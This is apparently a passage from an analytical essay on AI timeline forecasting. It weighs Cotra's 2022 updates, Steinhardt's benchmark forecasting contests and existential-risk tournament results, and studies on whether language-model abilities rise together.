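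OpenAI has since provided a partial test for robotics. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that by June 2024 the company was recruiting again, this time to train models that handle several kinds of data for other companies' robots. If such robots work well, it could be because companies collected more robot data, which would support Zaremba's explanation, or because knowledge from text and images makes robot data less necessary. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because text helped most when Python was scarce in OpenAI's transfer experiments. A forecaster would want to know how much robot data the successful systems had used, since the two explanations would have different implications for other domains with little data.

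### What disappointed Cotra

Cotra's August 2022 post also gave some reasons for longer timelines, but she thought they were a lot weaker than her reasons for shorter ones.

One was the slow commercial use of language models. She had expected things like assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. Either the models were less impressive than they seemed, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had believed.

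There were other explanations for the limited commercial use. One reader thought that large companies were holding back their models because an offensive answer could be a public relations disaster. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern blamed slow organisations, many of which were still working out how to use spreadsheets and the internet. He noted that businesses changed without much difficulty when the pandemic forced them to. Limited commercial use was the first of Cotra's reasons to stop applying. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after her post, and commercial use then grew very quickly.

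Another reason came from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla. Cotra's 2020 report assumed that the data needed to train a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8. The Chinchilla results suggested that it should grow in proportion to N to make the best use of computation. A model 1,000 times larger would then need 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times, so training it would take about four times as much computation as her report implied.

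Several readers thought this update went the wrong way, since DeepMind had found a way to train good models with less compute. Both sides had a point. Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so a rule that requires more data makes her date later. A forecaster who instead fixes the performance she wants, and estimates the compute needed to reach it, should move her date earlier. The disagreement is about whether brain size is a sensible target.

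In hindsight, the data rule mattered little. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of her forecasting model, finds that she predicted spending and the price of computation quite well but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms. She predicted 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year makes training 3.7 times as efficient, while 200 percent makes it 243 times as efficient, so this error made her timelines too long.

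Cotra also saw no sign that models could learn long, complex skills from scratch with little compute. She had predicted this, so it did not move her date back, but it helps balance lists of successes. Such skills, like a new branch of mathematics or a difficult video game, take a person a long time to master. The obvious way to train a model to learn them is to give it many to practice on, but each skill is then a single, very slow training example.

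Cotra did not accept GPT-3's few-shot learning as a counterexample. She argued that the model was only picking up a pattern that takes a moment to recognise, since a person who speaks English and French would see what to do after two translated sentences. Another candidate was EfficientZero, which learned video games from a couple of hours of play. She thought much of what it learned in that time was which way the paddle moves and that enemies kill you, which a person works out in 15 to 60 seconds. One reader replied that this comparison was unfair, because an adult has already spent years watching things move and collide.

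Cotra said she would change her mind if a model trained on several video games could then learn to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or if a language model did well after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. Codex and CLIP both needed far more data than a person could take in, so neither came close to the second standard. AlphaFold 2 did not learn new skills.

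### Tests chosen in advance

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest about four AI benchmarks. Sixty to seventy people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score any system would have reached on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check how surprised they were as well as how far off. These were the central forecasts and results for the first year:

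| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying small images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

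The scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. The video score was slightly higher than they expected, and the robustness score was lower. In 2021, Steinhardt had been startled that they expected a score above 50 percent on MATH by 2025. Systems reached 50 percent three years early. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. When his group first released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

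Cotra cited these results as a reason for shorter timelines because they were "not-cherry-picked". Steinhardt had committed to the four benchmarks before anyone knew the scores, and he reported the disappointing score along with the others. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give the results and thought she might be giving them too little.

The outcome still depended partly on luck. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from its model Minerva, on the very day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7 percent, so a day earlier the same forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH. A single date is a noisy measure of the pace of progress. MATH was also a new benchmark that few people had tried to beat. Scores often jump soon after a benchmark appears, as on LAMBADA, where they rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

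The forecasters may not have been very good. The prizes came to about $20 per question for the average participant, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a respected forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40 percent chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU score inside his interval, but he didn't think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), the summary of an invited talk, Steinhardt still concluded that progress had been much faster than predicted.

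The second year was less one-sided. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt made his own forecasts this time, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5 percent.

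Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He guessed that 11 points of the roughly 18-point gain on MATH came from a larger model, more data and a better balance between the two. Another 8 came from training the model on its own worked solutions, and about 1 was lost because it was trained on less mathematics than Minerva. By his rough estimate, then, scale accounted for most of the gain, but a large part came from a technique that no scaling law describes.

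A bigger tournament in 2022 asked 169 people about AI and other threats to humanity. They were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
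|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 32 to 60 times too high. So a general reluctance to believe in new technology doesn't explain their mistake about AI, which makes that mistake better evidence for the pace claim.

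It is less clear how much this bears on the date of AGI. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Those who had predicted the benchmark scores did not share a long-run view that others could adopt.

Forecasters have also adjusted since then. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts of 421 people were about right for two benchmarks, on AI research and difficult mathematics, and 20 points too low for one on computer security. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the public predictions it collected about that year overestimated AI progress. It warns that people who publish striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot of AI, which is a selection effect like the one in lists of successes.

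The contests support the pace claim for 2021 and 2022 better than any of the four systems could, but they cover a limited range of tasks. Progress exceeded forecasts most on MATH and MMLU, which are both written tests with definite answers. Progress on the robustness benchmark, which is probably more relevant to a car or a robot, was slower than forecast, and Steinhardt's contest included no forecasts of what a robot would do.

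### Whether abilities rise together

A long list of successes would mean more if AI systems that are good at one thing tended to be good at everything. Results from hundreds of general-purpose models on the same tests now provide some evidence on whether this is true.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of about 100 public language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three for about 97 percent. Within each family of models, ability on these components rose steadily with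 the logarithm of training computation. Families differed mainly in how much ability the same computation produced.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built an index on a similar idea. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a single ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

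score = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model two units better should score 88 percent. One number per model turns out to predict scores on many benchmarks reasonably well.

A single measure of general capability does not predict everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) found a second, smaller component on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks with tools but relatively weak at mathematics and vision. Ruan and colleagues had found that one of their smaller components mostly reflected programming, which fits with what extra training on code did for Codex.

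A common factor might reflect a general ability that helps with every task, but it might also reflect a company's resources. Companies that buy more computers also tend to collect more data, hire more people and work on every benchmark that customers care about, so scores would rise together even if the underlying skills had little to do with each other. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to improve a model in one domain only and see whether its other scores rise.

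Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on the same way of representing the world. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed the other items that each model placed closest to it, then compared the lists. The lists overlap if, for example, both models place a harbour scene near the same other scenes. The lists from better language models overlapped more with those from vision models, although the language models had been trained only on text.

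The overlap was small, at most about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) then showed that common measures of similarity tend to rise with network size, even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. So models of text and images seem to learn some of the same structure, but much less than "the same way of representing the world" suggests.

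If abilities do rise together, each of the four successes would be stronger evidence about AI in general, and so might be more relevant to TAI. But GPT-3 would already have provided much of that evidence, so DALL-E, CLIP and Codex would add less.

None of this research can settle what AlphaFold 2 adds to the evidence for shorter timelines. Ruan's group and Epoch AI compared general-purpose models that can all take the same tests, but AlphaFold 2 cannot answer an exam question or write a program. A common factor among language models does not show whether progress on them makes another system like AlphaFold 2 more likely. Finding out would require a record of specialised systems across many sciences, including systems that failed.
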